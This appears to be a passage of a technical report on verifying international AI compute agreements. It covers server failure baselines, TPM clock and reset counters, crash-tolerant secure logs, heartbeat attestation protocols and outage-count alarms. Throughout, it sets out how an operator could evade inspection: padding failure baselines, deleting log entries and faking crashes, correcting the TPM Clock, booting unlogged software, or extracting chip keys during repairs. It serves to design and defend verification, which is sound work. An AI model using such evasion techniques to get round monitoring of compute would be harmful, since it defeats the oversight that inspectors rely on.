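That handful of servers is typical. Kokolis and colleagues call servers that keep failing "lemons", and identified 24 in RSC-1 (1.2% of its servers) and 16 in RSC-2. Removing them cut the share of large jobs that failed from 14% to 4%. Lemons, driver bugs and dead switches all make failure counts vary more than they would if failures were random and independent, which statisticians call *overdispersion*. In a test that ignores overdispersion, an ordinary bad month will look like strong evidence of tampering.

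### What the records say about countries

ByteDance's record is the closest thing to an international comparison. The Chinese company, using Nvidia GPUs, had 1.4 failures per 1,000 servers a day in one job and 2.6 in another, compared with Meta's 2.3. Two jobs are weak evidence, and ByteDance counts failures differently from Meta, but the figures give no reason to think that Chinese operators are worse at running the same chips.

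The GPU models named in these four records are all made by Nvidia, so the records can't show how often Chinese-made accelerators fail. They also can't show how long repairs take when an operator holds export-controlled GPUs and can't get help from the manufacturer. To find out either, the inspector would need downtime records rather than job statistics like ByteDance's.

The records show that operators rely heavily on the chip maker. Kokolis and colleagues thank Nvidia's teams for help with failures, and a driver patch ended a wave of system-processor timeouts in Meta's clusters. Nvidia's Korean office was one of the five organizations involved in running Lablup's cluster. An operator without such help would presumably wait longer for fixes. It might also take parts from broken servers to repair others, and the stripped servers would never attest again.

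A government could cite all these difficulties honestly or exaggerate them, and an inspector with no independent figures for such hardware would struggle to dispute an exaggerated claim.

### Choosing what to expect from a site

A site's baseline is the number of gaps to expect if it is honest. Using a single world average as the baseline for every site would be unfair. If the inspector applied RSC-2's failure rate to the 2,000 servers of RSC-1, RSC-1 would have about 250 more failures a month than expected, none of them deliberate.

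Using each site's own history avoids this, but an operator who knows that the history will become the baseline has a reason to pad it, because more outages now would leave more room for unexplained missing attestations later. The operator could raise the count without breaking anything, by adopting stricter health checks, running harder workloads or routinely removing whole groups of servers, and each of these is a defensible engineering choice. Padding would reduce the site's computing output, since chips that really are out of service do no work.

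In a supervised trial, inspectors would watch repairs and use what they saw to set the baseline. This would expose invented faults. But a one-month trial at RSC-1 could have produced a baseline of 2.5 or 17.5, depending on the month, so the trial would have to last most of a year and start again whenever the operator installed new hardware. Supervision also wouldn't stop an operator from working the chips unusually hard during the trial. And a trial on a brand-new cluster might record early faults, making the baseline too high once engineers have fixed them.

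The maker's repair returns are harder to fake, because someone has to hand over a broken part, but they miss nearly all errors. Delta replaced four A100s in 895 days, during which Cui and colleagues counted 14,821 errors. GPU returns would also leave out faults in other components, and GPUs accounted for only 28% of the faults when Meta tested its lemon servers. Returns are more useful as a cross-check between sites. RSC-1 replaced GPUs at three times RSC-2's rate, which is consistent with its failure rate being 2.8 times as high. An operator who claimed three times the usual outages with no extra returns would need to explain the discrepancy. The check doesn't work for GPUs that can't go back to the maker.

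The inspector could also compare a site with similar ones, but a good match would have to include the workload as well as the chips, age and cooling. RSC-1 and RSC-2 are about as well matched on hardware as two sites could be, and their failure rates still differ almost threefold. Many operators would want to keep their workloads secret.

A statistical model can combine a site's own record with everyone else's, so that sites may differ but a short record doesn't count for too much. In its simplest form:

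baseline = w × (site's own average) + (1 − w) × (average of all sites)

w = B / (B + M / n)

B is the variance between the long-run averages of different sites, M is the variance of one site's monthly rate around its own average, and n is the number of months on record. In an invented example with values of roughly the right size, the standard deviation is 2 between sites and 4 between months at one site, so B = 4 and M = 16. One site averages 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers a day, and the average of all sites is 3.

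| Months on record | Weight on the site's own record | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 5.6 |

An honest operator with poor hardware gets most of the allowance it needs, but only after a year. The formula also limits padding but doesn't prevent it. If an operator inflated its average by 2, the baseline would rise by 0.4 after one month and by 1.5 after twelve. In practice the weight should grow more slowly, because a bad driver can spoil several months in a row, and twelve similar months give the inspector less information than twelve independent ones.

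ByteDance uses a basic failure model to decide how many spare servers to keep. It estimates from past data how often a machine fails in a day, treats failures as independent, and keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases. For jobs on 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 servers, that came to 2, 2, 3 and 4 spares, which fits a rate of about 1.2 failures per 1,000 servers a day. Assuming independence is reasonable for a company that only risks a slow restart, but an inspector who assumed it would raise far too many false alarms.

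Pooling works best with many unrelated sites, but an agreement on AI might cover only a few large operators. If one government controlled half of the sites, it could pad the failure counts at all of them and raise the average that the inspector uses to judge every site. The inspector could guard against this by leaving a government's sites out of the average used to judge them, but would then have even fewer sites to compare.

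## What one server's records show after a reset

A baseline helps an inspector judge a whole site. When a silent server comes back, as most eventually do, the inspector can also examine that server's own records. Suppose an eight-GPU server that should attest every hour sends a report at 9 a.m. on Monday and its next at 9 a.m. on Wednesday. The inspector can ask for the log of how the server started up, the clock and counters in its security chip, the GPUs' own attestations, and the ordinary error logs. Signatures make all of these much harder to falsify except the error logs, which the operator can edit freely.

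### The boot log

In a measured boot, a server hashes its startup software into protected registers, just as a chip does. On most servers these registers are in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security component separate from the GPUs. The hashes can show that something changed but not what. To find what changed, investigators can use the event log, an ordinary file that lists, in order, everything the server hashed as it started, such as the firmware, its settings and the core of the operating system.

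Anyone who controls the server can edit this log file, but the inspector can catch the edit. The inspector starts from the register's initial value, applies the hashing rule to each line of the log in turn, and compares the result with the value the TPM signed. If someone removed or changed a line, the two values won't match.

The inspector also needs to know what the values should be. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* explains that the company publishes reference values for each software release, but only for registers that have the same value on every machine. Other registers vary with the hardware and settings, so the inspector has to read the event log and decide whether, say, a new disk explains the difference.

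The boot log covers only the latest startup, because the registers return to their initial values at every reset. If a server started three times during the gap, the inspector can see what loaded the third time but not the first two. The log also normally ends soon after the operating system loads, so a program that staff launch an hour later does not appear in it.

### The TPM's clock and counters

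The TPM keeps some information across resets. Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the industry standard for these components, defines five fields that matter here:

- *Time* is how long the TPM has had power since it was last switched on.
- *Clock* is the total time the TPM has had power since someone last cleared it. It stops when the power is off.
- *resetCount* goes up by one whenever the TPM starts afresh and loses its temporary state, as in an ordinary reboot.
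- *restartCount* goes up when the machine wakes from suspension, or when software starts a newly measured environment without a reboot. It returns to zero at each reset.
- *Safe* shows whether the TPM can guarantee that the current Clock value doesn't repeat an earlier one.

An administrator can print all five with the command documented in tpm2-tools' *tpm2_readclock(1)*. Every attestation the TPM signs includes all of them except Time, which the inspector can request separately. The standard has had later editions, so an inspector would have to check which edition a particular TPM follows. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists version 185, from March 2026, as the latest.

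The Safe field exists because permanent memory wears out if the TPM writes to it too often. The standard lets a TPM save its Clock as rarely as once every 2²² milliseconds, or about 70 minutes. If the power fails between saves, the Clock restarts from the last saved value, which can be more than an hour behind, and Safe reads "no" for a while. In an orderly shutdown, the server notifies the TPM first, the TPM saves the exact value, and Safe normally reads "yes" when the power returns. Soon after a restart, Safe is therefore a fair indication of whether the server shut down properly.

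The Trusted Computing Group illustrates the need for resetCount with a machine that attests to trusted software, switches to untrusted software, carries out a transaction, reboots, and attests to trusted software again. Without the counter, the verifier would see two good attestations and no sign that anything happened between them.

To protect privacy, the TPM adds a secret constant to both counters when it signs with certain kinds of key. The inspector can still see how much a counter has changed, but not its true value. Each key has its own constant, so if the operator created a new attestation key during the gap, the inspector couldn't compare the counters from before and after. An agreement would need to require operators to keep the same key or use a kind that doesn't hide the values.

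### What the GPUs and the error logs add

The GPU attestation identifies the chips. Besides the checks described earlier, NVIDIA's list of fields includes the GPU's model and unique identifier, the versions of its driver and startup firmware, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. The latest version has an optional field for the GPU's physical connections to the switch chips that link it to other GPUs. If this field changed, someone might have moved the GPU to a different board.

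The list has no clock, running time or reset counter, so a GPU that worked throughout the gap could return the same report as one that sat in a box, apart from the nonce and signature. The operator wouldn't need to turn on "confidential computing", the mode that protects a customer's data from the server's owner, to provide the report, because NVIDIA's attestation toolkit also supports GPUs outside that mode.

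Error logs can show why a reset happened, which the signed fields don't. The operating system records crashes, lost network links and GPU errors, and a separate management controller on most servers records power and temperature. Anyone with administrator access could invent or delete entries. But a false log also has to agree with the signed fields, which is harder than just making it plausible. For example, if the log shows one reboot but resetCount has gone up by four, the operator has to explain the other three resets.

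A missing error message proves much less, because hardware can fail without producing the usual error code, as it often did in Meta's RSC-1 cluster.

### Three gaps of 48 hours

The records below are invented. In each case, the server sends a TPM attestation with its GPU reports, and the inspector compares the last set before the gap with the first set after it.

In the first case, someone cuts a network cable soon after the 9 a.m. report, and staff replace it two days later. In the second, the operating system freezes on Monday morning, and the server stays on until staff cut the power and restart it at 8 a.m. on Wednesday. In the third, staff shut the server down properly at 9:30 a.m. on Monday, move it to another building, and switch it on at 8:30 a.m. on Wednesday. Time and Clock are in hours.

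| Field | Before the gap | Cut cable | Host crash | Powered down and moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 600 | 648 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Clock | 9,000 | 9,048 | 9,047.4 | 9,001 |
| resetCount | 41 | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| restartCount | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Boot registers | match | match | match | match |
| GPU identities | eight GPUs | same eight | same eight | same eight |
| GPU measurements | match | match | match | match |
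| Error log | normal | link lost on Monday, restored on Wednesday | stops on Monday without a shutdown message | orderly shutdown, then nothing until Wednesday |

The GPU rows and boot registers are the same in all three cases, so an inspector who received only GPU attestations could not tell them apart. The cases differ only in the TPM's clock fields, resetCount and the error log.

After the cable cut, the Clock has advanced by the full 48 hours without a reset. This fits the operator's explanation, but it also means that all eight GPUs had power throughout and could have done up to 384 GPU-hours of hidden work, more than either of the other two records allows.

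The crash record isn't much more useful to the inspector. The frozen server's TPM had power for nearly the whole gap, so its Clock advanced just as it would have if the GPUs had been training a model. The 0.6 hours missing from the Clock were lost when staff cut the power between two saves. The single reset is the startup in the current boot log, so there was no hidden startup in between. But the inspector has no measurements of anything the server loaded between Monday's report and Wednesday's restart, as in the Trusted Computing Group's example. The management controller's temperature readings might help, because a frozen server usually runs cooler than one training a model, but the operator could edit those too.

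The record of the move is the most useful because the Clock is 47 hours short. The server had power for only one of the 48 hours, enough for eight GPU-hours. An operator would find this shortfall difficult to fake because software can set the Clock forward but never back. An abrupt power cut can make the Clock lose up to 70 minutes, but losing 47 hours that way would take at least 41 cuts, and each would raise resetCount. Someone with the right password can also slow the Clock, by about a third at worst according to the Trusted Computing Group, so 47 hours with the power on would still add more than 30 hours.

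The Clock measures only how long the TPM had power. If staff had taken the eight GPUs out on Monday, run them in another server and put them back on Wednesday, the table would look the same. The limit of eight GPU-hours therefore holds only if the GPUs stayed in this server. The inspector would need seals, cameras or a running-time counter inside each GPU to establish that. The table also doesn't show that the server changed buildings, because the readings would be the same if staff had switched it off for two days and left it in its rack.

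The inspector would also have to stop the operator's software from correcting the Clock. The Trusted Computing Group expects system software to set the Clock forward after each startup to make up for the time without power. On a server managed this way, the Clock would read 9,048 after the move, erasing the best evidence that the server had been off. Time and resetCount would still show that the server had restarted, but not how long it had been off.

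Small discrepancies in the Clock mean little by themselves. The standard allows it to run up to 15% fast or slow, so 48 hours could appear as anything from 41 to 55 hours. The hourly reports from before the gap would show the inspector how fast a particular TPM's Clock runs.

### Innocent events that look like tampering

Real records will often be messier than these three. Technicians may restart a server several times to test a repair, so it is not unusual for honest maintenance to raise resetCount by five. But the inspector has no boot log for any of the extra restarts. Some other routine events change the fields that an inspector would check for tampering.

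| Event | What changes | What it looks like | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Boot registers change, and resetCount goes up | Altered startup software | The new values match the maker's published ones |
| Replacement of the main board | The TPM's identity, Clock and counters are all new | A different server answering for the old one | The same GPUs and network cards, and the old board |
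| Dead battery on the board | Dates in the error log jump back, sometimes by years | A forged or reordered log | The TPM's Clock continues as normal |
| Clearing of the TPM, for instance before a reinstallation | Clock and resetCount go back to zero, and the old attestation key stops working | Erased history | The TPM still has its factory identity |
| GPU memory repair | A GPU measurement no longer matches | A modified GPU | The check passes with a newer driver |

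NVIDIA has documented a case of the last of these. On some Hopper GPUs, a repair permanently switches off a faulty memory channel so that the customer doesn't have to return the GPU. This changes measurements that the attestation covers, and driver versions before r550.127.05 don't accept the change as legitimate. In its advisory, NVIDIA warns that the resulting failures might look like a security compromise and recommends a newer driver. The timing is awkward for an inspector because the repair takes place during diagnostics on a faulty GPU, so the server would stop reporting, return a few days later, and fail its first check.

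An inspector could test the operator's explanation by having the newer driver installed and repeating the check. Knowing which measurement failed would also help. The first version of NVIDIA's list of fields included the positions of mismatched measurements, but the latest version doesn't.

A new main board is harder to deal with because the server's TPM history ends with the old board. (Some TPMs are plug-in modules that staff can move to the new board, but then the inspector has to worry about modules being moved to the wrong server.) The other parts can provide some continuity, since several of NVIDIA's recent network cards can attest too, according to its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. If the eight GPUs and the network cards are all the same as before, a broken board is a reasonable explanation. The inspector should still ask to see the old board,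 and its TPM if possible, because the TPM's final Clock value would show how long it had power after the last report.

Sometimes the server's records show no fault because the fault was elsewhere. Intel's attestation service relies on an NVIDIA service to check the GPU evidence. If NVIDIA's service is slow or unavailable, Intel's service returns no result, and the nonce may expire while the server waits. The TPM fields would then look just like those in the cut-cable record, but the server's log would not show a lost link. The inspector would have to check the verification service's records, and would probably find that many other servers had failed to attest at the same time.

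Even a monotonic counter, which can only go up, can show a misleading gap after a power cut. An inspector might have the TPM number every attestation so that a missing number would reveal a missing record. The counter never goes back, even if someone deletes it and creates another with the same name. But if it is a type designed for frequent updates, the TPM saves it only occasionally, and after an abrupt power cut sets it to the highest value it could have reached since the last save. In an example from the Trusted Computing Group, the counter jumps by 3,166, which an inspector could mistake for 3,166 missing records. An ordinary counter avoids this problem because the TPM saves every increase. With only one attestation an hour, these saves probably wouldn't wear the memory enough to matter.

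### When a crash excuses missing log entries

The error log in the crash record stopped on Monday morning. The TPM fields are consistent with the operator's claim that the server froze then, but also with the server working for two more days and the operator deleting the log entries from those days before cutting the power.

Secure logs have a standard defence against deletion and forgery. The software uses a secret key to calculate an authentication code for each log entry, then derives a new key from the old one with a one-way function and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in on Wednesday finds only Wednesday's key and can't forge Monday's entries. A verifier who holds the first key can recalculate all the others and check the whole log. Secure logging is available in ordinary software. The manual page for syslog-ng's *secure logging*, for example, describes a template that uses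 a key stored on the machine that keeps the log.

*Secure Logging with Crash Tolerance* (Blass and Noubir, 2017) showed that a crash undermines this defence. A computer holds new log entries in temporary memory before writing them to disk, so a real crash destroys the latest entries and can leave the stored keys inconsistent. An intruder can delete entries and then crash the machine on purpose, which leaves the log looking as it would after a power failure. The verifier can't tell how long the log used to be.

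Attestations give an inspector a limited check on a server's log. If the server attested at 9 a.m. but its log stops at 8 a.m., the crash can't have happened at 8. But this helps only with entries from before the gap in attestations, and an evader would most want to delete the entries from during the gap.

Blass and Noubir's solution, SLiC, encrypts the entries and scatters them through the file. Suppose ten events end up in the order 7, 2, 10, 4, 9, 1, 6, 3, 8, 5. A real crash would typically destroy the most recent events, 9 and 10, wherever they are. Someone who cut the last three lines from the file would instead remove events 3, 8 and 5. The positions look random, but the verifier has the secret that generated them and can work out which events are missing. A real crash can also damage a few older entries that the software was moving at the time, and the verifier can work out which ones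 those could be.

The protection is strong even for small deletions. Imagine a log of 1,000 entries in which a crash could plausibly have destroyed any of the last 20. If an intruder deletes one entry without knowing which event it holds, there is a 2% chance that it falls among those 20. With five deletions, the chance that all of them do is about 1 in 530 million:

(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) / (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996)

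### An adversary who watches the log

SLiC assumes that the intruder sees the file only once, at the time of the break-in. An operator under an AI agreement owns the server and can look at the disk at any time. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li, 2019) considers this stronger adversary, an insider who can see the log after every new entry. The insider can save a copy on Monday, put it back on Wednesday, delete the current keys and crash the machine. Monday's copy is a genuine log with every entry in its proper place, so the verifier finds nothing wrong and concludes that the server crashed on Monday.

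Avizheh and colleagues argue that no scheme can prevent this if the verifier has only its own initial key and nothing reliable survives the crash. Some trace of the log's latest state has to be out of the adversary's reach. They therefore add a small protected memory that holds the current keys. The adversary can't read it while the system runs normally, but may gain access later, when breaking into and crashing the machine. A trusted hardware module could provide this memory, but its records, like those of the TPM and the GPUs, can be trusted only if the keys in the chips stay secret.

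The protected memory holds two keys, one that changes with every log entry and one that changes with probability 1/m at each entry. A genuine crash might destroy the fast-changing key in the middle of an update, but the slow one will almost always survive, and its value shows the verifier roughly how far the log had got. If someone restores an older log, the slow key will probably match a point later than that log's last entry, which exposes the substitution. Deleting both keys doesn't help an adversary. A genuine crash would very rarely destroy both, so the verifier rejects the log when both are missing.

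The remaining risk is that the slow key didn't change during the period that the adversary wants to erase. If c is the number of entries that an honest crash could destroy, and the adversary removes c entries plus a further ℓ, the chance of success is at most:

(1 − 1/m)^ℓ × 1 / (⌊c/m⌋ + 1)

The half-brackets mean rounding down. In Avizheh and colleagues' test, the computer received up to 500 events a second and could hold them in temporary memory for 30 seconds, so c was about 15,000. They set both c and m to 2¹⁴, or 16,384. The second factor is then one half, and the adversary's chance falls below 1% once ℓ reaches about 64,000 entries, which is just over two minutes of logging at 500 entries a second. Deleting two days of such a log would have practically no chance of success.

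These settings wouldn't suit every server. On a machine that logs one event a second, 64,000 entries cover nearly 18 hours, and an adversary could remove much of that with a fair chance of success. Lowering m to 30 would bring that span back to about two minutes, but in the worst case about one honest crash in 30 would then destroy both keys, causing the verifier to reject an honest log. Avizheh and colleagues suggest adding more slow keys. With a second one that also changes about once every 30 entries, the worst case falls to one honest crash in 900.

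The method is also fairly fast. On a desktop computer, it logged just over a million entries in about 40 seconds, or about 26,000 a second, compared with 95 seconds for SLiC and 2 seconds with no protection. The entries stay readable and in their original order, whereas searching a SLiC log requires decrypting and reordering it first.

Another approach is to make lost entries recoverable. *Forward Integrity and Crash Recovery for Secure Logs* (Blass and Noubir, 2019) describes a log that combines each entry with the contents of several cells in a table, typically five, so that the verifier can reconstruct lost entries from what remains. The verifier can recover about √n lost entries from a log of n, or 1,000 from a million, and the log takes up only 12% more space than the plain entries. An operator can't blame a crash for missing entries within that limit, because the verifier can recover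 them.

All of these designs protect entries the server has already written, but they can't make it write new ones. An operator could restart the server with software that keeps no log, run it for two days, and then restart it with the approved software. The protected log would be intact, with a two-day gap that looks like an ordinary outage. The boot registers would also match, because they cover only the last startup. But resetCount would have gone up by two instead of one, and the Clock would show that the server had power the whole time, unless the operator set it forward to hide the outage it claimed.

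## Protocols that treat a silent device as an attacked one

When a server comes back after a silence, its signed records can be trusted only if the keys in its chips are still secret, and a long gap gives an operator time to extract one. Researchers who design networks of small devices, such as factory sensors, building controls and drones, have the same worry, because anyone who can reach a sensor can take it to a laboratory. Several of their protocols therefore treat a device's absence as evidence of an attack.

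### How long it takes to steal a key

Extracting a key from a chip usually means removing its packaging, mechanically or chemically, and exposing the wiring underneath. The device has to be off for at least part of that work. If the fastest such attack took ten hours, nobody could have opened a device that had answered every two hours.

Estimates of the minimum time a device must be offline for a physical attack vary widely. *Tampering with Motes* (Becher, Benenson and Dornseif, 2006) tested attacks on sensor hardware because most security protocols assumed that an attacker could take over a captured sensor completely, and nobody knew how much effort that took. *DARPA* (Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2016) cites that work and puts the time offline at several hours to weeks. *slimIoT* (Ammar, Washha and colleagues, 2018) assumes only that an attack takes at least a few minutes. Designers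 have to plan for the fastest attack anyone can manage, so they must allow less silence as attack tools improve.

In the DARPA protocol, every device regularly broadcasts a signed message called a heartbeat, and every other device logs it. Complete logs show that no device was away long enough for an attack. A missing heartbeat doesn't prove an attack, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge, because messages also get lost and devices break. They accept these false alarms because their priority is never to miss an attack.

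These protocols also don't cover attacks that need no outage. An attacker can sometimes work out a key by measuring a running chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, which takes between a few minutes and a day. Ibrahim and colleagues expect somebody to notice the bulky equipment this requires, but in an operator's own data centre, the people who would notice it work for the operator.

*On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 40 protocols and identifies three ways to detect an absent device: heartbeats, secrets that change so often that an absent device falls behind, and attestation at intervals shorter than the fastest attack. Hourly attestation from AI chips would already be an example of the third, provided nobody could open a chip in under an hour.

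### One heartbeat at a time

DARPA scales badly. With 10,000 devices that all log one another, each round takes on the order of 100 million messages, and a single lost message puts the whole network under suspicion. SCAP, the protocol Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer (2017) presented in *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks*, replaces the many heartbeats with one that all devices share.

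Before deployment, a trusted party stores two heartbeats, the current one and the next one, in a protected part of each device, along with some keys. Each heartbeat is a secret random number. In every period, the devices then do the following:

1. One device, the leader, makes the "next" heartbeat the current one, generates a new random number to be the next, and tells its neighbours that it has one.
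2. A neighbour replies with a message encrypted under a key that combines the current heartbeat with a secret shared by only those two devices.
3. If the leader can decrypt the reply, the neighbour must hold the current heartbeat. The leader then sends it the next one, encrypted in the same way.
4. The neighbour stores the new heartbeat and offers it to its own neighbours, and the exchange repeats across the network.

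A device that is off for a whole period misses a heartbeat. It can't calculate that heartbeat from earlier ones, because they are unrelated, and it can't obtain later ones, because each request requires the one it missed. The other devices use the heartbeat to encrypt all the protocol's messages, so the absent device can no longer take part. When the verifier asks for attestations, the request reaches only devices with the current heartbeat. The verifier presumes any device missing from the combined report is compromised.

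The heartbeat period can be at most half as long as the fastest attack, because a device stores the next heartbeat as well as the current one. Both expire within two periods, so a thief who opened the device in less time than that could find a secret that was still valid. If opening a device took ten hours, the period could be five hours at most.

SCAP's weak point is the leader, so Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer added an election to handle outages and broken connections. They reserve the last part of each period for it. Any device that hasn't received a new heartbeat by then generates one and sends it out with its identity number. Each device adopts the heartbeat sent with the lowest number, and the device with that number becomes the new leader. The network can therefore keep running if it loses its leader, and so can a group of devices cut off from the rest. In simulations with 60 moving devices,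 all the working ones agreed on a leader within 150 seconds on average.

The election can't help a device that was off for a whole period, because a device also needs the current heartbeat to take part. Two groups that spent a period apart would hold different heartbeats, so reconnecting them would presumably require outside help.

Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer also simulated how often SCAP shuts out healthy devices. They let devices move at random within a square kilometre and assumed that an attack takes at least ten minutes. The first false alarm came after an average of 2.4 days with 60 devices and 65 days with 90. The usual cause was a single device that had moved out of range.

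slimIoT is more forgiving. Its verifier releases a chain of keys in which each key is the hash of the one that follows, so a device that missed one can calculate it when the next arrives. In a simulation with 50 devices, the worst run would have produced seven false alarms, and this recovery step cut them to two. It works for a message lost in transit. A device that spent a week in a repair shop would still miss the updates it needs.

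### Healthy, compromised or unknown

Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *PADS*, reject the presumption of guilt. A healthy device may be busy, out of range or asleep to save its battery, while a compromised one may stay quiet to avoid detection. They therefore consider it wrong in principle to conclude that a silent device is compromised, and their protocol has three verdicts:

| Verdict | Code | What the verifier knows |
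|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | The device took part, and its software is correct |
| Compromised | 00 | The device took part, and its software is wrong |
| Unknown | 11 | Nobody could reach the device |

Each device checks its own software at a set time and enters the result in a table of the whole network, with every other device marked unknown. The table records unknown as 11, healthy as 10 and compromised as 00. Neighbours exchange tables and combine them with a bitwise AND, which keeps a 1 only where both tables have one, so any result replaces "unknown" and "compromised" overrides "healthy". The verifier can then ask almost any device for the full table. In simulations with about 8,000 moving devices, 95% of them held results for 95% of the network in under 70 seconds.

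The third verdict separates devices that failed a check from devices that nobody has heard from, though it adds no evidence about the silent ones. An inspector learns much more from a failed check than from silence, and if a protocol labelled both "compromised", the few useful results would be hard to find among hundreds of broken servers. Ambrosin and colleagues still let a cautious verifier treat unknown devices as compromised, and the verifier can change that decision for a different site or length of silence.

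Under PADS, a compromised device can remain "unknown" for as long as it stays quiet. Each round also starts with a blank table, so a device that disappears for a month and then passes a check is recorded as healthy again. Under SCAP, any absence counts against a device permanently. Starting each round afresh makes sense for PADS, which considers only attacks through software, but an inspector worried about stolen keys has to keep a record of the absence.

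Neither protocol can determine whether a silent device is broken. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, still listed identifying faulty devices in such networks as an unsolved problem.

### Twenty-nine servers a day

AI servers stay in range, but they break and then wait for parts. An invented example site has 100,000 chips in 12,500 eight-chip servers, all attesting hourly. It has 2.3 outages per 1,000 servers a day, or about 29 a day in total. Salpekar and colleagues reported that rate for interruptions to Meta's recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Each interruption is assumed to silence one server, for five days on average.

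A rule that excluded every server after one missed attestation would exclude all 29 of these honest servers every day, along with their roughly 230 chips. If the operator also opened the chips in one server a month, that server would be one of more than 860 excluded that month. If excluded servers could never return and failures were spread evenly, half the site would be excluded after about 300 days. In practice, a few unreliable servers fail repeatedly, so the site would shrink more slowly, but no operator would agree to such a rule.

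The rule excludes any server that stays silent for longer than the fastest attack would take. If opening an AI chip takes longer than an hour, the inspector can allow longer silences. How much this helps depends on how repair times vary around the five-day average. The table below assumes an exponential distribution, with many short repairs and a few very long ones, so the share of outages lasting more than T days is e^(−T/5).

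| Fastest attack | Honest outages that last longer | Honest servers excluded per day | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99% | 29 | 1.0 |
| 12 hours | 90% | 26 | 1.1 |
| 3 days | 55% | 16 | 1.8 |
| 1 week | 25% | 7 | 4.1 |
| 2 weeks | 6% | 2 | 16 |

SCAP itself would exclude somewhat more servers. Its period is half the attack time, so some outages shorter than the attack time also span a whole period.

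The last column shows why the premise works for sensors but not here. Every physical attack outlasts the limit, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the share of outages from ordinary faults that also outlast it. In a network where healthy devices rarely vanish for more than a few minutes, a 12-hour silence is strong evidence of an attack. At the example site, a silence that long is only 1.1 times as likely under an attack as under an ordinary fault. Even if the fastest attack took two weeks and one outage in 1,000 were an attack, a server that stayed silent for two weeks would have less than a 2% chance of having been attacked.

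An operator could also wait for a real fault and open the chips during the repair. About 144 servers would be out of service at any moment, so it would have many to choose from. The protocols for small devices assume that an outsider steals from a trusted owner, but at an AI site the suspect owns every device. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer's protocol can identify individual compromised devices only if more than half of the network is sound, and Ibrahim and colleagues think that nothing can stop an attacker who captures every device. The inspector could at least avoid relying on neighbouring chips by receiving each attestation directly, which would mean only about 28 attestations a second at the example site.

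The minimum attack time also applies only to stealing keys, whereas a server with an unplugged network cable could start hidden computing immediately. Exclusion is a weaker penalty here too, because a GPU shut out of an attestation stream can still train a model.

### Letting honest machines back in

The heartbeat rule would still be useful, because it makes a stolen key unusable if the device missed a heartbeat while the thief was extracting the key. To keep that benefit, an agreement would need a way for honest servers to return after missing a heartbeat.

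SCAP already lets the trusted party enrol a device at any time by giving it the current heartbeat. At an AI site, the inspector could do this after examining a repaired server for signs of opened chips. Removing a chip's packaging should either stop the chip working or leave visible damage. If each examination took two hours, checking 29 servers a day would require seven or eight full-time inspectors. Alternatively, one inspector could examine a random tenth of the servers and let the rest return unexamined. An operator who had opened chips in 30 servers would have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of avoiding detection, assuming that the inspector always recognises an opened chip.

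Better hardware could reduce the number of absences. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer ran SCAP's cryptography on an 80 MHz microcontroller, and the protocol needs only 104 bytes of permanent storage, plus 20 for each neighbour. A similar microcontroller with its own battery and network connection could keep responding while the rest of the server waited for a replacement part. It would have to be inseparable from the GPU, or the operator could detach it and leave it running while opening the chip elsewhere.

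A failure of the outside line needs different treatment because it would make all 100,000 chips miss the same heartbeat. *SAFEd* (Visintin, Conti and Toffalini, 2019) describes an earlier protocol, PASTA, in which devices regularly produce a joint, timestamped token that attests to every device that took part. If AI chips did this among themselves, the operator could hand over the stored tokens once the line was working again. The tokens would show which chips had stayed present, but not what they had computed.

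The inspector could also combine the three verdicts with a record of past absences. A silent server would count as unknown. If it returned before anyone could have opened a chip, it would rejoin automatically. After a longer absence, it would stay unknown until the inspector had examined it or a random draw had not selected it for examination. A verdict of "compromised" would require positive evidence, such as a damaged chip or a wrong measurement. One protocol in Ahmadi and colleagues' survey, HolA, has a similar waiting period. When a device misses an attestation, HolA starts a heartbeat check and presumes an attack only if the device remains absent for the minimum attack time.

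To use these protocols, the inspector would need to know how quickly a well-equipped laboratory can extract a key from an AI chip. The estimates of minutes, hours or weeks come from research on sensors and other small embedded devices. That research assumed the attackers were thieves, and a state could afford better tools.

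## Testing the gaps at a site of 100,000 chips

An inspector who can't tell why one server stopped sending attestations can still check whether the whole site has too many outages. The example site's 12,500 servers average 28.75 outages a day. Even if the operator is honest, the site will have 20 on some days and 38 on others, so the inspector has to know how much variation to expect from chance.

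### A threshold for one day

If outages are independent and their average rate is steady, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution. When the mean is μ, the probability of exactly x outages is:

P(x) = μ^x × e^(−μ) / x!

The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, or about 5.4 here. A common choice is to set the alarm three standard deviations above the mean, at 44.8, so the inspector would investigate any day with 45 or more outages. The probability of 45 or more outages in a day is 0.30%, which means about one false alarm a year.

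Moving the threshold trades false alarms against detection. The last column of this table assumes that the operator silences ten extra servers every day.

| Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm each day | False alarms | Chance of detection each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 outages | 2.7% | 10 a year | 44% |
| 45 outages | 0.30% | 1 a year | 18% |
| 50 outages | 0.02% | 1 in 13 years | 5% |

### When the baseline is wrong

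All of these figures assume that 28.75 is the right average. The 18-minute figure from Salpekar and colleagues would mean 80 a day. If the example site were honest but really had 80 outages a day, its count would look far too high:

(80 − 28.75) / 5.36 = 9.6 standard deviations above the mean

Chance would essentially never produce such a count. The alarm would go off every day, and the inspector would seem to have overwhelming evidence against an honest operator. A smaller error would also cause frequent false alarms. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, the site would have about 47 outages a day and set off the alarm on two days out of three. If the inspector instead expected 80 outages a day when the true rate was 28.75, the operator could silence 51 extra servers every day without raising the average count above the 80 expected.

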